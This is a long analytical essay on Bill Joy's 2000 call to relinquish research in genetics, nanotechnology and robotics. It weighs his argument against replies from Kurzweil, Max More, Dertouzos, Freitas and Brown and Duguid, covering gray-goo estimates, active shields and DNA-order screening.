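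Joy took to showing friends the quotation and watching their faces when they learned who had written it. Doing the same thing in print caused problems. Within days, The Register complained in *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* that sensationalists had pounced on that one extract. Reiss (2003), in *Hope Is a Lousy Defense*, quotes Joy as wishing that online readers of the essay could tell more easily when he was speaking and when he was quoting someone else.

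At about the same time, Joy found a similar forecast in a book by Hans Moravec, a founder of the robotics programme at Carnegie Mellon University. Moravec compared humans to the marsupials of South America. When the Isthmus of Panama joined the continents, slightly more efficient mammals came south and wiped out nearly all the marsupials within a few thousand years. Moravec wrote that in a completely free market, robotic industries would compete for matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford to live. He thought governments could put this off, perhaps for a long while, by taxing the robots' output to support people.

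In *Robot*, Moravec (1999) expected machines to reach human intelligence by 2040 and surpass it by 2050, and he regarded them as humanity's children. In an earlier book, *Mind Children*, he had looked forward to machines that could maintain, reproduce and improve themselves. Human culture would then pass from one generation of machines to the next without needing people. In a 1995 interview that Elon University includes in a collection of predictions, he called human extinction "in our present form" the best thing we could hope for.

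The comparison with marsupials overlooks ownership. Animals compete for food for themselves, but an industrial robot's owner collects what it earns. Robots could price people out of existence only if they or their companies held property and used it for themselves, or if their owners let everyone else starve. Joy quotes the passage without asking which of these Moravec had in mind.

Joy then flew to Los Angeles to have dinner with Danny Hillis, a supercomputer designer whose judgement he trusted more than anyone's. Hillis told him that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. This did little to answer Kaczynski, because the changes in his scenario are also gradual and people get used to them.

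Two other things turned Joy's unease into an argument. He remembered Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*, in which a molecular biologist, driven mad by the murder of his family, makes and releases a new disease. In the summer of 1999, the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that molecular electronics, which uses single molecules as circuit parts, had become practical. Joy had expected computer chips to stop improving in about 2010, but he now expected another thirty years of progress. He thought computers would be a million times as powerful by 2030, enough for an intelligent robot. He also thought the breakthrough to Drexler's assemblers was likely within twenty years. Only the urgency of his argument depends on these dates.

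Joy gave a short version of his argument in a talk, *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads*, at the American Academy of Arts and Sciences on 2 October 1999. The academy's bulletin could not print it until May 2000 because of his agreement with *Wired*.

### From replication to relinquishment

The essay is partly a memoir, with digressions on *Star Trek*, Michelangelo and Joy's grandmother, and he never lists his premises. In order, they are roughly these:

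1. Genetics, nanotechnology and robotics can produce things that copy themselves.
2. Using them will take knowledge, but no rare materials or large facilities.
3. Companies are developing them for profit, so they will spread.
4. Nobody can recall an idea once it is out.
5. Defensive shields would fail, or would be as dangerous as the things they were meant to stop.
6. Escape into space is no answer.
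7. Therefore people should stop pursuing certain kinds of knowledge.

Joy had spent much of his career on computer networks, where messages can multiply out of control and, at worst, disable a machine or network. He feared the same process in the physical world. Speaking to Walker in *An Interview with Bill Joy* (2000), he compared a self-copying robot to a wild rabbit and an engineered organism to the flu, which takes over part of the body and directs its own copying.

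The Harvard Crimson reported a talk in May 2000 in which Joy said that someone might soon distribute "a self-propagating bomb" as easily as someone had just distributed the "I Love You" computer virus. That virus spread fast because it reached many similar computers that were ready to run it. Human bodies are also numerous and much alike, so an engineered disease would have similar conditions for spreading, but a nanomachine loose in a field would not. The premise is therefore strongest for genetics, where the replicators already exist. To suggest that self-replication might be easier than people supposed, Joy cited a 1996 report of a protein fragment, 32 amino acids long, that can promote its own synthesis. The Register thought this was a very long way from machines that copy themselves, which seems right.

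Joy's claim that knowledge will be enough is a forecast. He told Walker that all three fields were becoming work done on computers, so the barrier to entry would get very low and finally disappear. He granted that biologists still needed laboratory experiments. In the essay he remarks that we are lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician and not a molecular biologist. That remark makes sense only if training in biology matters a good deal, because otherwise a clever mathematician could have looked up what he needed.

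Joy had better evidence about commerce. Governments had developed nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, largely in their own laboratories. Companies were developing the new technologies, and American regulators had already approved about fifty genetically engineered crops for unlimited release. As Drexler had pointed out, each step paid for itself. Joy later told Reiss that markets kept funding these fields because they "don't have to pay the bill" if something goes wrong. A footnote in Joy's essay cites a paper by David Forrest, who observed that no developer of nanotechnology could bear the cost of destroying the biosphere. Joy concluded that legal liability would not protect anyone, leaving only government regulation, which he did not find comforting.

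Joy used the Manhattan Project to show how hard it is to stop work once it has begun. The physicists had started because they feared that Hitler would get the bomb. Shortly after Germany surrendered, some of them met to discuss whether to stop, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the work at Los Alamos, argued for continuing. His stated reason was that the United Nations, soon to be formed, should know about atomic weapons in advance. Joy thought the project's momentum was a more likely explanation, because the first test was so near. The physicists had also worried that the test might set fire to the atmosphere. They went ahead after a revised calculation, according to Joy, put the chance of this at three in a million.

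Joy expected less warning than there had been with the atomic bomb. The bomb needed a large and difficult final step, but the breakthrough to self-replication might come as suddenly as the news that scientists had cloned a mammal. By then it would be too late to decide whether to give up the research, because ideas can't be taken back.

Joy considered two ways of living with the danger and rejected both. One was Drexler's active shields, which would work as a kind of immune system for the living world. Joy replied that an immune system can attack the body it protects. He also pointed to the Strategic Defense Initiative, a 1980s plan to shield the United States from Soviet missiles. His general reason, he told Walker, was that an attacker needs to succeed only once, so a defence has to be perfect against both known and unknown threats.

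That is nearly true of nuclear missiles, since a single one can destroy a city, but less true of things that replicate. An epidemic grows only while each case causes more than one new case on average. If vaccines, masks and isolation bring the average below one, the epidemic shrinks, even though every measure sometimes fails. So self-replication makes an attack worse, but it also allows an imperfect defence to work. Joy did not consider this. Enormous numbers of people may still die before the average comes down.

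Some people had suggested leaving Earth instead and colonising the galaxy with self-copying probes. Joy asked who would take responsibility for the billions who stayed behind, and he thought the colonists might take the problem with them.

Even if all these premises are true, Joy still has to show that the danger is great enough to justify giving up the benefits of the research. He quoted the philosopher John Leslie, who put the risk of human extinction at 30 per cent or more, and Kurzweil, who gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through" and admitted to being an optimist. Both estimates are personal judgements. Joy himself listed treatments, perhaps cures, for most diseases among the benefits. Drawing on the French writer Jacques Attali and the Dalai Lama, he argued that people have a limited need for more things, that near-immortality is only one idea of utopia, and that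 a society based on concern for others would be a better one. This may persuade a healthy reader to give up some comforts, but someone waiting for one of those cures could reasonably think that Joy had underestimated the loss.

### Inspectors, oaths and whistleblowers

Joy thought countries could verify relinquishment, though with difficulty. The harder it is to tell forbidden work from legitimate work, the more inspectors have to see. Like Drexler, he thought nuclear work was much easier to monitor than commercial work in genetics or nanotechnology. He therefore called for a verification regime like the one for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale, covering computer networks as well as physical sites.

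This was a poor model because the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system. Joy foresaw two of the obstacles. Companies would not want inspectors to learn their trade secrets, so he suggested new forms of protection for intellectual property. People would also object to losing privacy and freedom, but he did not say how to overcome this objection.

Joy also wanted scientists and engineers to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath, and to report colleagues who broke it, even if they suffered greatly for it. He was extending an appeal by Hans Bethe, a senior Manhattan Project physicist, who had asked all scientists to stop work on weapons of mass destruction. Joy wanted whole professions to refuse, backed by inspectors, which could in principle do more than Wiener's refusal on his own behalf.

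Joy never got much further than this. In *Our Technological Future*, a profile from that October, Dixon (2000) found little practical advice in the essay beyond relinquishment. Joy told Reiss in 2003 that a list of solutions would have made the essay less striking. He had written two books since the essay but published neither. The first was a wake-up call that he no longer thought anyone needed, and the second was a book of remedies that did not satisfy him. He still wanted an oath and international organisations to promote ethical conduct, but his proposal was by then much weaker than worldwide inspection. He said that scientific communities should police themselves rather than have the government do it, because centralised programmes don't work.

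### Problems with the argument

If ideas can't be taken back, as Joy assumes, then his remedy, relinquishment, has to come before the discovery. That makes it hard to use, because at that point nobody can show that the dangerous technology is possible, while the people who want to go ahead can point to definite benefits.

Joy knew in 1989 what Drexler had said about replicators, but he put it aside because physicists doubted that the technology would work. He became alarmed ten years later, when he heard that part of it was practical. Governments and companies are unlikely to act on less evidence than Joy needed, since he was well informed and later wrote the best-known essay on the danger.

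The best reply for Joy is that an idea gets out in stages. By 2000 anyone could read that assemblers might be possible, but nobody had a working design. This is Bostrom's distinction between a hazardous idea and hazardous data. People might still agree not to take the last steps. But that policy would be narrower than limiting the pursuit of knowledge, and closer to what Kurzweil recommended. It also requires recognising the last steps in advance, which is difficult if the final breakthrough is small, as Joy feared.

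Joy's main example also does not fully support his conclusion. He called the American decision to abandon biological weapons "a shining example of relinquishment", and noted that, like his own argument, it rested on the concern that others could easily copy such weapons once someone had done the hard work of creating them. But the United States gave up a weapons programme, which a president could close by order, and biologists went on studying germs. Joy's other examples have the same limitation. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 did not stop research in chemistry, and his proposal to cut the world's nuclear arsenals to a hundred warheads would have left knowledge of physics intact. The Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international agency, came closer, but no one adopted it. Joy gives no example of a society that decided not to pursue some kind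 of knowledge and kept to that decision.

Joy's premise about commerce also creates a problem for his case. At a Stanford symposium on 1 April 2000, *Will spiritual robots replace humanity by 2100*, a speaker who was almost certainly Moravec argued from Joy's own premises that the chance of stopping these technologies was "essentially zero". He said that they need no special materials, that people can work on them on a small scale, and that any company that improves a process slightly will grow at a rival's expense. Joy partly agreed. He told Markoff (2000), who reported on the essay as it came out, that he doubted anyone could rein in such advances in the commercial world.

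The speaker's "essentially zero" is too strong, because a firm with an incentive to do something may still obey a law against it. But whatever makes relinquishment seem necessary also makes it hard to enforce, and Joy needs a reason to think enforcement would succeed where shields would fail. He required shields to be perfect, and if a single leak is enough for disaster, a ban has to be perfect too. If an imperfect ban is worth having because it gains time or reduces the number of people with the capability, an imperfect shield may be too, for the same reasons.

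It is also unclear whom Joy was trying to stop. In the essay he worries about the power that technology will give to "extreme individuals". In April 2000 he told Salon that commercial companies didn't worry him and that he wanted to avoid a point where "crazy people" could do the damage. But in the same year he told Walker that he was less concerned about a megalomaniac out of a James Bond film than about a normal business venture with a disastrous result nobody had foreseen.

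Joy could fear both the malicious individual and the careless company, but they call for different measures. An oath and protection for whistleblowers might well prevent an accident at a company, where many people see the work and most of them want to avoid being killed by it. Neither would stop a man like the biologist in *The White Plague*. Stopping him would require keeping the knowledge, or the means of using it, from him and therefore from many harmless people too. The case for giving up knowledge therefore rests mainly on the malicious individual, while the measures Joy described in most detail suit the careless company.

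### Joy and his predecessors

The table sets Joy's warning beside five earlier ones.

| | What replicates | Is malice needed? | Who could cause the harm | Is it reversible? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butler, 1863 | Machines, which people breed at first | No, only the wish for better machines | Everyone who uses and improves them | Only if people act at once, and perhaps not even then | Destroy all machines |
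| Wiener, 1947–64 | Machines that copy what other machines do, though the danger does not depend on it | No, a badly chosen purpose is enough | Armed forces, and owners who hand decisions to machines | Perhaps not, if the machine acts too fast | Refuse to help, and think through a technique before releasing it |
| Von Neumann, 1955 | Nothing has to | No, ordinary rivalry is enough | States | He saw no way to stop technical progress | No ban, but patience, flexibility and intelligence |
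| Good, 1965 | Machines design better successors | No | Whoever builds the first ultraintelligent machine | He does not discuss it | Make the machine docile, by a method he does not give |
| Drexler, 1986 | Assemblers | No, but deliberate misuse worried him more | States above all, though one replicator could be enough | Perhaps not, without preparation | Keep the democracies ahead and build active shields |
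| Joy, 2000 | Engineered organisms, nanomachines and robots | No, but malice makes it likelier | A state, a company, a small group or one person | No | Give up some research, with inspections and an oath |

The entry for von Neumann covers only his essay on technology, which leaves out his theory of self-copying machines. He may have had larger changes in mind. *The coming technological singularity*, an essay by the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, quotes a colleague's recollection that von Neumann spoke of accelerating progress towards a point after which human affairs, as we know them, could not continue. Vinge thought von Neumann meant ordinary technical progress, not machines more intelligent than people.

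Haldane, Wells and Drexler had between them already covered most of what is in Joy's row of the table. But Joy applied one argument to three fields that people usually discussed separately, and he gave much more weight to the individual than Drexler or von Neumann had.

Newspaper coverage focused more on Joy than on his argument. Garreau (2000), in *From Internet Scientist, a Preview of Extinction*, and Markoff both stressed that the warning came from a man who had built some of the technology. Markoff wrote that such warnings had usually come from social critics or from scientists outside the mainstream. That overlooks Wiener and von Neumann, but it was rare for a senior executive at a computer company to give such a warning during an internet boom. In the same month, Joy had a mostly cheerful cover article in *Fortune*, and he explained the difference in tone by saying that the article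 dealt with the short term. Dixon reports that by October Joy was giving a talk or writing an article on the subject at least once a week, and that people had compared his essay with Einstein's 1939 letter warning President Roosevelt that an atomic bomb might be possible. Einstein, however, wanted the government to speed up the research.

Joy started from premises similar to von Neumann's and Drexler's but reached a different conclusion. They had expected a ban to fail and looked for ways to live with the technology. Joy thought those ways would fail, so he returned to the idea of a ban. Butler's imaginary country had tried something similar, but Joy was proposing an actual policy, for people who could still read about the technology they were giving up.

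## The case for building defences and banning only a little

Joy and Kurzweil agreed about the dangers. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, wrote that he had helped bring them to Joy's attention, and that he often ended up defending Joy against people who thought such technologies were impossible. He expected that a routine biotechnology laboratory would soon be able to make a pathogen more destructive than an atomic bomb. But he thought stopping whole fields of research would be a mistake, and wanted narrow bans, regulation, police surveillance and technical defences instead.

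### Banning designs instead of fields

Kurzweil argued that the benefits and dangers of technology come out of the same research. He quoted Kaczynski's point that medicine depends on progress in chemistry, physics, biology and computer science. He agreed that nobody can keep only the good parts of modern technology, but disagreed that people should give it all up, because most people two centuries ago led short, poor and disease-ridden lives.

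In *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, Hughes (2007) mentions that the watchdog group ETC called for a moratorium on all nanotechnology research. Kurzweil thought such a ban would fail for the reason Drexler gave, that there was no single project to close. He also said that giving up the research would be "economic suicide" for a company or a country. In his view, a government ban would drive the work underground and leave only terrorists with the expertise.

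Kurzweil overstated this last point. People who work in secret have trouble hiring colleagues, buying equipment and learning from published results, so a ban would slow them down too. His argument holds only if a ban would slow defenders more than attackers. That is plausible if the attackers are governments with secret laboratories, but less so if they are individuals who depend on what other people publish and sell.

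In 1875 Britain barred private experiments with explosives and rockets. Freitas and Merkle quote the writer Glenn Reynolds, who says that this is why German missiles later hit London rather than British missiles hitting Germany. But the German missiles came from military programmes, and the ban on private experiments didn't stop the British government from starting one of its own.

Kurzweil's alternative was fine-grained relinquishment, which meant giving up only narrow parts of a technology. His first example in 2000, from guidelines the Foresight Institute was drafting, was that nanotechnologists would agree not to build anything that could copy itself in a natural environment. His second was a ban on self-copying machines that carry their own copying instructions. In 2005, he and Joy applied the idea to information when they objected to the publication of the 1918 influenza virus's genome.

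The second rule relies on a design by the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle called the broadcast architecture. Unlike von Neumann's machine, Merkle's machines carry no description of themselves, and copying goes roughly like this:

1. A central computer sends out an instruction.
2. Every machine in range carries it out, for instance by moving its arm or placing an atom.
3. After enough instructions, each machine has built another.
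4. The new machines can receive instructions but have no copy of them, so when the computer stops sending, the copying stops.

A machine that escapes into a river can't reproduce there. It is also simpler to build, since it doesn't need to store the whole plan. But somebody could break into the computer or record the instructions and play them back, so the design protects better against accidents than against theft. Kurzweil also conceded that the design is impossible in biology, because organisms carry their own DNA. He hoped that nanotechnology would one day replace DNA with codes supplied from outside. Until then, this safeguard is missing from genetics, where Joy had the strongest case.

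Drexler revised his warning in 2004. In a paper with Chris Phoenix, which Freitas and Merkle quote, he argued that molecular manufacturing does not need free-living replicators. A "nanofactory" could make products, including parts for more nanofactories, so production could still grow by doubling. But its machinery could not move about, live on natural materials or evolve.

According to the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a runaway replicator would need to move around, protect itself from chemicals and ultraviolet light, carry a complete set of instructions, digest whatever it found and turn the result into copies of itself. A manufacturer has no reason to put all of this into one tiny device. The Center concluded that molecular manufacturing carries "absolutely no risk" of producing gray goo by accident, but nobody can know that about machines that haven't been built. Still, the accident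 that made Drexler's book famous now looks much less likely than deliberate misuse.

The revision also helps the case for a narrow ban, because companies would not have to give up a profitable product. Phoenix and Drexler wrote that governments can and should prohibit anything resembling a dangerous self-replicating nanomachine. Freitas and Merkle compare this with the law on explosives, which lets anyone buy a highway flare, requires a licence for stronger fireworks and restricts nuclear explosives to a handful of states. The Foresight Institute's earlier *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse* proposed separating experimental devices from approved products. Devices that passed inspection could become cheap and plentiful, so customers would have little reason to break the rules.

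Freitas and Merkle admit that people still buy banned narcotics and that outlaw regimes still use poison gas. A narrow ban therefore needs defences behind it.

### More and Dertouzos

The philosopher Max More thought relinquishment was unworkable and immoral. He wrote in Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000) that six billion people would never agree to give up technologies that promised wealth, medicine and military power. He had helped to found the institute, which promoted the use of technology to overcome ageing and other human limits.

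More compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God requires little sacrifice and might bring an infinite reward. Relinquishment likewise looks like a good bet if it greatly reduces the chance of extinction and requires little sacrifice. But More thought a global ban had practically no chance of success, and that a partial ban would make disaster more likely by disarming responsible people. He also thought the sacrifice would be enormous, because billions would go on dying of diseases and old age that the new technologies might cure. Even if relinquishment did improve the odds of survival, he said, it might not be the right choice, because he valued the search for knowledge and progress above mere survival. Few people who fear extinction will agree with him on that, and better forecasts won't settle a disagreement about values.

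Max More was less confident than Kurzweil about narrow bans. He thought careless or hostile developers would ignore them, so he wanted open societies to develop the technologies first and use them for defence. But leading in a technology doesn't always provide a defence against it. The United States built the first nuclear weapons and has had thousands of them, yet it still can't reliably stop a large missile attack. It relies on the threat of retaliation, which is of little use against someone who releases a disease anonymously. More also dismissed genetic engineering as an insignificant danger compared with nanotechnology and runaway AI, although it was the only one of the three that already had working replicators.

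Michael Dertouzos, who directed the MIT Laboratory for Computer Science, objected that nobody can judge technologies in advance. In his MIT Technology Review column *Not By Reason Alone* (2000), he recalled that he and his colleagues built shared computers in 1963 to spread the cost of a $2 million processor. The Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, began as a way to avoid buying more machines. Both turned out to matter because they let people share information. Dertouzos asked how anyone could choose which technologies to forgo when people still disagree about whether cars have been good for society.

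Dertouzos had dismissed the dangers as largely imaginary. In *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, Kurzweil replied that you don't need to foresee every use of biotechnology to see the danger if every college laboratory can make a self-copying pathogen. This seems right, and it also supports Kurzweil's own proposal, because people couldn't choose narrow bans if they couldn't judge any technology in advance.

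Dertouzos answered that the ratio of good to evil uses of a technology matches the ratio of good to evil people, which stays about the same over time. Even if that ratio is constant, the total harm depends on how much harm one person can do. If one person in a million is a murderer, the police can deal with him when he has an axe, but he endangers everybody when he has a contagious disease. By the end of the exchange Dertouzos had accepted Kurzweil's guidelines, regulation, technical defences and surveillance as partial remedies, so the two men's practical positions were similar.

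### Active shields and the heat of replication

Drexler proposed active shields made of nanomachines that would recognise and destroy dangerous replicators in the environment. Joy doubted that anyone could build such a shield in time, and he feared that it might attack the living world. That fear is reasonable, because machines that can find and destroy an unfamiliar replicator anywhere on Earth could do great damage if they mistook living cells for dangerous replicators.

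Whether anyone needs such a shield depends on how fast replicators could spread. In the month that Joy's essay appeared, Freitas (2000) tried to work this out in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*. "Ecophagy" is his word for replicators eating the environment. He estimated that the smallest plausible replicator would contain about 70 million atoms and might copy itself in 100 seconds. If nothing slowed it, its descendants could consume all life on Earth in about two hours.

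Several things would slow the replicators down. If they drifted on the wind at ten metres a second, they would take nearly a month to cover the Earth from one starting point. This offers little protection against a deliberate attack, since replicators released from a million evenly spaced places would need only about 40 minutes. They could also run short of sulphur, because existing designs used more of it than living things contain. Waiting for it could make copying up to 41 times slower, although a designer might find a substitute. Bare rock contains very little energy, so the machines would mostly have to consume living things, which provide both carbon and fuel.

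The most important limit is heat. Building things atom by atom gives off energy, which Freitas puts at about 100 megajoules per kilogram for the methods he could foresee. The Earth warms until it radiates as much energy as it receives:

P(machines) + P(sun) = 4πR²εσT⁴

Here P is power, R is the Earth's radius, T is its average surface temperature, ε measures how well the surface radiates and σ is a physical constant. For a chosen temperature limit, the equation gives the most heat the machines can produce, and therefore how fast they can copy themselves.

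If the replicators warm the Earth by only about 4°C, which Freitas thought people would notice almost immediately, they need about 20 months to convert all living matter. They can work faster if they run hotter, but even if they raise the average temperature to 27°C, they reach the heat limit when their total mass is only 0.001 per cent of that of living things. Getting that far might take a few hours, but the remaining 17 doublings take about seven months, so their growth slows before they do most of the damage.

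These figures depend heavily on the 100 megajoules. Drexler had calculated that nearly reversible chemistry might need only a thousandth as much energy. The last doubling could then take about 1,000 seconds without boiling the water the machines needed. Freitas replied that nobody had a design this efficient.

The 20-month figure also requires the machines to have fuel other than living matter. By Freitas's own estimates, converting all living matter at 100 megajoules per kilogram would give off about five times as much energy as burning all of it. Machines with no other fuel would run out after roughly four months at the same four degrees of warming, having burned most of the living world instead of turning it into copies. Four months would still be long enough for people to notice.

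Freitas also considered replicators that would start somewhere other than on plants and animals.

| Where they grow | What they use | How fast | How people might detect them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea floor | Methane and dissolved carbon dioxide | No overall time given | By heat, once they weigh about 20,000 tonnes, less than a billionth of the carbon available |
| Air | Carbon dioxide and sunlight | They block out the sun in two days | By dimming, about 3.5 hours before the sky is covered |
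| Rock surfaces | Minerals and sunlight | At least 2.6 years to weigh as much as all living things | By sampling soil and rock |

The airborne case is the weakest part of Freitas's argument. He proposes a fleet of nanomachines that would sweep the atmosphere with tiny nets, starting from a million sites. One sweep would take about 24 hours, far longer than the warning time. He replies that the attacking machines would no longer grow exponentially once the sky was dark, so the defenders could catch up. Better dust monitors might also detect the attacking machines much earlier. At his growth rate, detecting them at a hundred-millionth of their final mass would give about 14 hours of warning. Either way, somebody would have to make the nets and put them in place beforehand.

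Freitas wanted an immediate moratorium on building foraging replicators, satellites to watch for unusual heat, and a long research programme on defences. Joy, replying in late 2000, called a nanotechnological shield "outlandishly dangerous". Freitas preferred defenders that could not copy themselves, which partly answers Joy, because their errors would not multiply. But he also described a system of about 10²¹ microscopic monitors that would check every plant and animal cell on Earth roughly once a year. Even if the monitors worked perfectly, whoever controlled them would have machines inside every living person.

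A mailing-list message from May 2000, *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, objected that the calculations, even if all correct, did not show a safe path to nanotechnology. Its author expected better jet fighters and mass-produced nuclear weapons to arrive first. In 2004, Phoenix and Drexler similarly argued that ordinary weapons would be easier to build than runaway replicators and would attract more investment.

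### Computer viruses as a test case

Kurzweil's main evidence that defences can work came from computer viruses. When they first appeared, people feared that more sophisticated ones would destroy computer networks. Instead, antivirus software and other defences kept the damage, by his estimate, to much less than 0.1 per cent of the benefit people got from computers.

He gave no source for the estimate, and an average is the wrong measure for Joy's purposes, because a technology can do far more good than harm for years and then kill most of its users. Kurzweil anticipated the objection that computer viruses are rarely deadly and argued that this supported his case. Because viruses are fairly harmless, he wrote, more people release them and defenders are more relaxed, whereas a lethal replicator would provoke a much stronger response.

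Some of the comparison carries over to biology. Defenders in both fields collect samples of new threats, share them and look for recognisable features, and both can succeed without stopping every infection. Defenders against disease also have an advantage, because diseases need people to come into contact and usually take days to pass from one person to the next, whereas a computer worm can spread around the world in minutes.

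Repair is much harder in biology than in software. A software company can write a fix and send it to millions of machines at almost no extra cost. A vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and delivered to clinics, and people then have to be persuaded to take it. The owner of an infected computer can also wipe it and restore a backup, whereas deaths from a disease can't be reversed.

Covid-19 was a good test of Kurzweil's prediction about a stronger response. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and British and American regulators authorised vaccines that December, which was very fast by earlier standards. The response was as intense as he expected but far slower than an antivirus update, and about one and a half million people had died by the time the vaccines were authorised.

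The people involved may differ too. Freitas and Merkle quote the journalist Clive Thompson, who found that the most skilled virus writers often published their code without releasing the viruses, and that some sent copies to antivirus companies first. The people who released viruses were often teenagers with little idea of how they worked. One Austrian programmer showed Thompson a program that produced a malicious file after he answered a few questions. The virus example is encouraging about defenders, but if dangerous biology ever became this easy, the experts' restraint would no longer protect anyone.

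### Getting the defences first

Bostrom gave a more general form of the argument, known as differential technology development. He recommends slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. This can work even if every technology eventually arrives, because the order in which they arrive matters. A vaccine that exists before a disease does much more good than one that comes a year later.

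Freitas and Merkle recommended much the same for nanotechnology in 2004. They wanted responsible groups to build defences quickly while others were held back. They quote Joy as saying in late 2003 that people needed to "give the good guys a head start". This differs considerably from his position in 2000, when he rejected defensive shields altogether.

In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a version called defensive accelerationism, or d/acc. He wanted developers to favour technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack or control them, such as better ventilation against airborne disease and more secure software. He also wanted to avoid defences that concentrate power. An air filter protects people in a room without monitoring them, so Joy's objection to shields doesn't apply to it. But many technologies are hard to classify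 as defensive or offensive. The same laboratory methods can help make a vaccine and study how a virus might evade it.

Screening DNA orders is one of the clearest attempts to put a narrow defence into practice. Researchers often buy made-to-order DNA from specialist companies, which can compare the requested sequence with known dangerous ones and check who the customer is. As Kurzweil pointed out, an organism can't fetch its DNA from a central computer every time it reproduces, but an order does pass through a company once, before the DNA exists. The company can refuse the order, which limits access to the material even if the sequence is public.

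In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that it had found a weakness in several screening tools. The team worked with toolmakers on a fix before publishing, which is also good practice in computer security. The improved tools flagged, on average, about 97 per cent of the test sequences that the researchers thought most likely to be harmful. The test took place entirely on computers, so it doesn't show how many of the missed sequences would have worked.

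Screening only helps if companies do it, and the first US guidance, issued in 2010, was voluntary. In 2024 a White House framework required federally funded scientists to buy from companies that screen, and in May 2025 a presidential order directed officials to revise or replace it. Such a rule gives companies a strong commercial reason to screen, but it doesn't bind buyers without federal funding.

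### What would show that defence can keep pace

Freitas compares attack with defence by the mass each side needs. Suppose a replicator copies itself every 1,000 seconds and a defender takes 10 seconds to find and disable one. A defending force with one hundredth of the replicators' mass can then hold their numbers steady. If finding one takes 10,000 seconds, the defenders need ten times the replicators' mass. Detection is therefore likely to be most of the difficulty.

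If cases of a disease double every four days and nothing slows them, one case becomes more than the world's population after 33 doublings, or a little over four months. A real epidemic would slow before then as it ran out of people to infect. A vaccine that takes eleven months can't protect people from such a disease on its own. Early detection, masks, clean air or isolation would have to hold the disease back until the vaccine was ready.

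Realistic exercises would be good evidence for Kurzweil if health authorities detected an unfamiliar disease within its first few doublings and kept each case from causing more than one other while a vaccine was made. Repeated unannounced tests of DNA companies would also support him if the companies caught nearly all the dangerous orders and closed gaps before anyone exploited them. The evidence would favour Joy if new tools kept opening gaps faster than defenders could close them, or if, despite good monitoring, a disease spread widely before anyone noticed it. A long period without an attack would be weaker evidence for either man, because it might only mean few people had tried.

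## The case that society limits technology, and how the forecasts of 2000 turned out

Joy and Kurzweil accepted much the same forecasts and argued about what to do, but John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid doubted the forecasts themselves. Brown was chief scientist of Xerox and directed its Palo Alto research centre, where Drexler and Merkle had both worked, and Duguid was a social researcher at Berkeley. Their reply, *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000), appeared within weeks of Joy's essay, and *Don't Count Society Out* (2001) expanded the argument.

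Brown and Duguid thought optimists and pessimists made the same mistake, which they called tunnel vision. Both extrapolated from the technology alone, as if governments, courts, customers and neighbours would do nothing while it developed. Brown and Duguid also complained that futurists count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", treating every step after the first as trivial. They said Joy's essay went too quickly from genetic engineering to a man-made plague, from simulated nanomachines to runaway ones, and from a self-copying protein fragment to a species of robots.

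### Three forecasts that went wrong

In 1940 R. M. Langer, a physicist at Caltech, told readers of *Collier's* magazine that uranium-235 would soon heat and light their homes. He predicted that a nuclear plant the size of a typewriter would power the family car, though families would make most journeys by nuclear rocket. He also expected cheap energy to abolish cities, nations and social class. He said that only "difficulties of detail" remained, although nobody had worked any of this out. As late as 1974, some experts expected the United States to have 4,000 nuclear power plants by the end of the century. It had about 100 when Brown and Duguid wrote.

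They gave much of the credit to protesters, regulators, worried neighbours and treaties. That is reasonable for power stations, although high costs mattered too, but it doesn't explain the absence of nuclear cars. A reactor in a car would need tonnes of shielding to protect the passengers, so the idea was hopeless before anyone could protest. Langer's forecast is good evidence that forecasters skip steps, but much weaker evidence that society can stop a technology that works.

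Their second example was Thomas Malthus, who argued around 1800 that population would outgrow food. A population that doubles every 25 years becomes 2⁸, or 256, times as large in 200 years, while a food supply that grows by its original amount every 25 years becomes only nine times as large. Brown and Duguid point out that the world's population had grown about sixfold, and that Malthus had not foreseen better farming or smaller families.

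This is unfair to Malthus, who never expected 256 times as many people. He gave the figure to show that something would have to stop the growth, and he thought it would be mostly hunger, disease and the difficulty of supporting a family. His real mistake was about what would slow it. His theory implies that families are largest where food is plentiful, but today they are generally smallest in rich countries. The example therefore supports Brown and Duguid better than their own version does, because social change did slow a doubling process in a way no one could have foreseen from the arithmetic, although it took more than a century.

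Genetically modified crops were their most recent case. The industry seemed unstoppable in the late 1990s, until European regulators, Indian farmers and American activists resisted it. Monsanto suspended its research on sterile seeds. Aventis had earned less than $1 million from licensing StarLink, an engineered maize, then faced costs of hundreds of millions of dollars when it turned up in other people's grain. One supporter of the technology told the *New York Times* that food biotechnology was dead.

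Farmers kept planting more engineered crops, from about 44 million hectares in 2000 to about 190 million in 2019. *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (2021), by the astronomer and the psychologist, notes that more than 300 million Americans had eaten such crops for two decades without harm, while the European Union still severely restricted them. Over the same period, the price of reading a human genome fell from $3 billion to less than $1,000, and laboratories learned to make genes and simple genomes from scratch. Both developments matter far more than modified maize to Joy's fears about engineered diseases, yet they met far less resistance. Public resistance can clearly slow a technology, but it doesn't reliably target the dangerous ones.

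### Replicators and their surroundings

Brown and Duguid answered the fear of self-replication more directly. An organism or machine can copy itself only in surroundings that suit it, and people can change those surroundings. For example, cities developed sanitary codes, discouraged spitting and tracked infectious diseases, and a computer's owner can disconnect it from the network. Brown and Duguid quoted Merkle as saying that artificial replicators work only in "carefully controlled artificial environments", and inferred that the first ones would be weak and easy to control.

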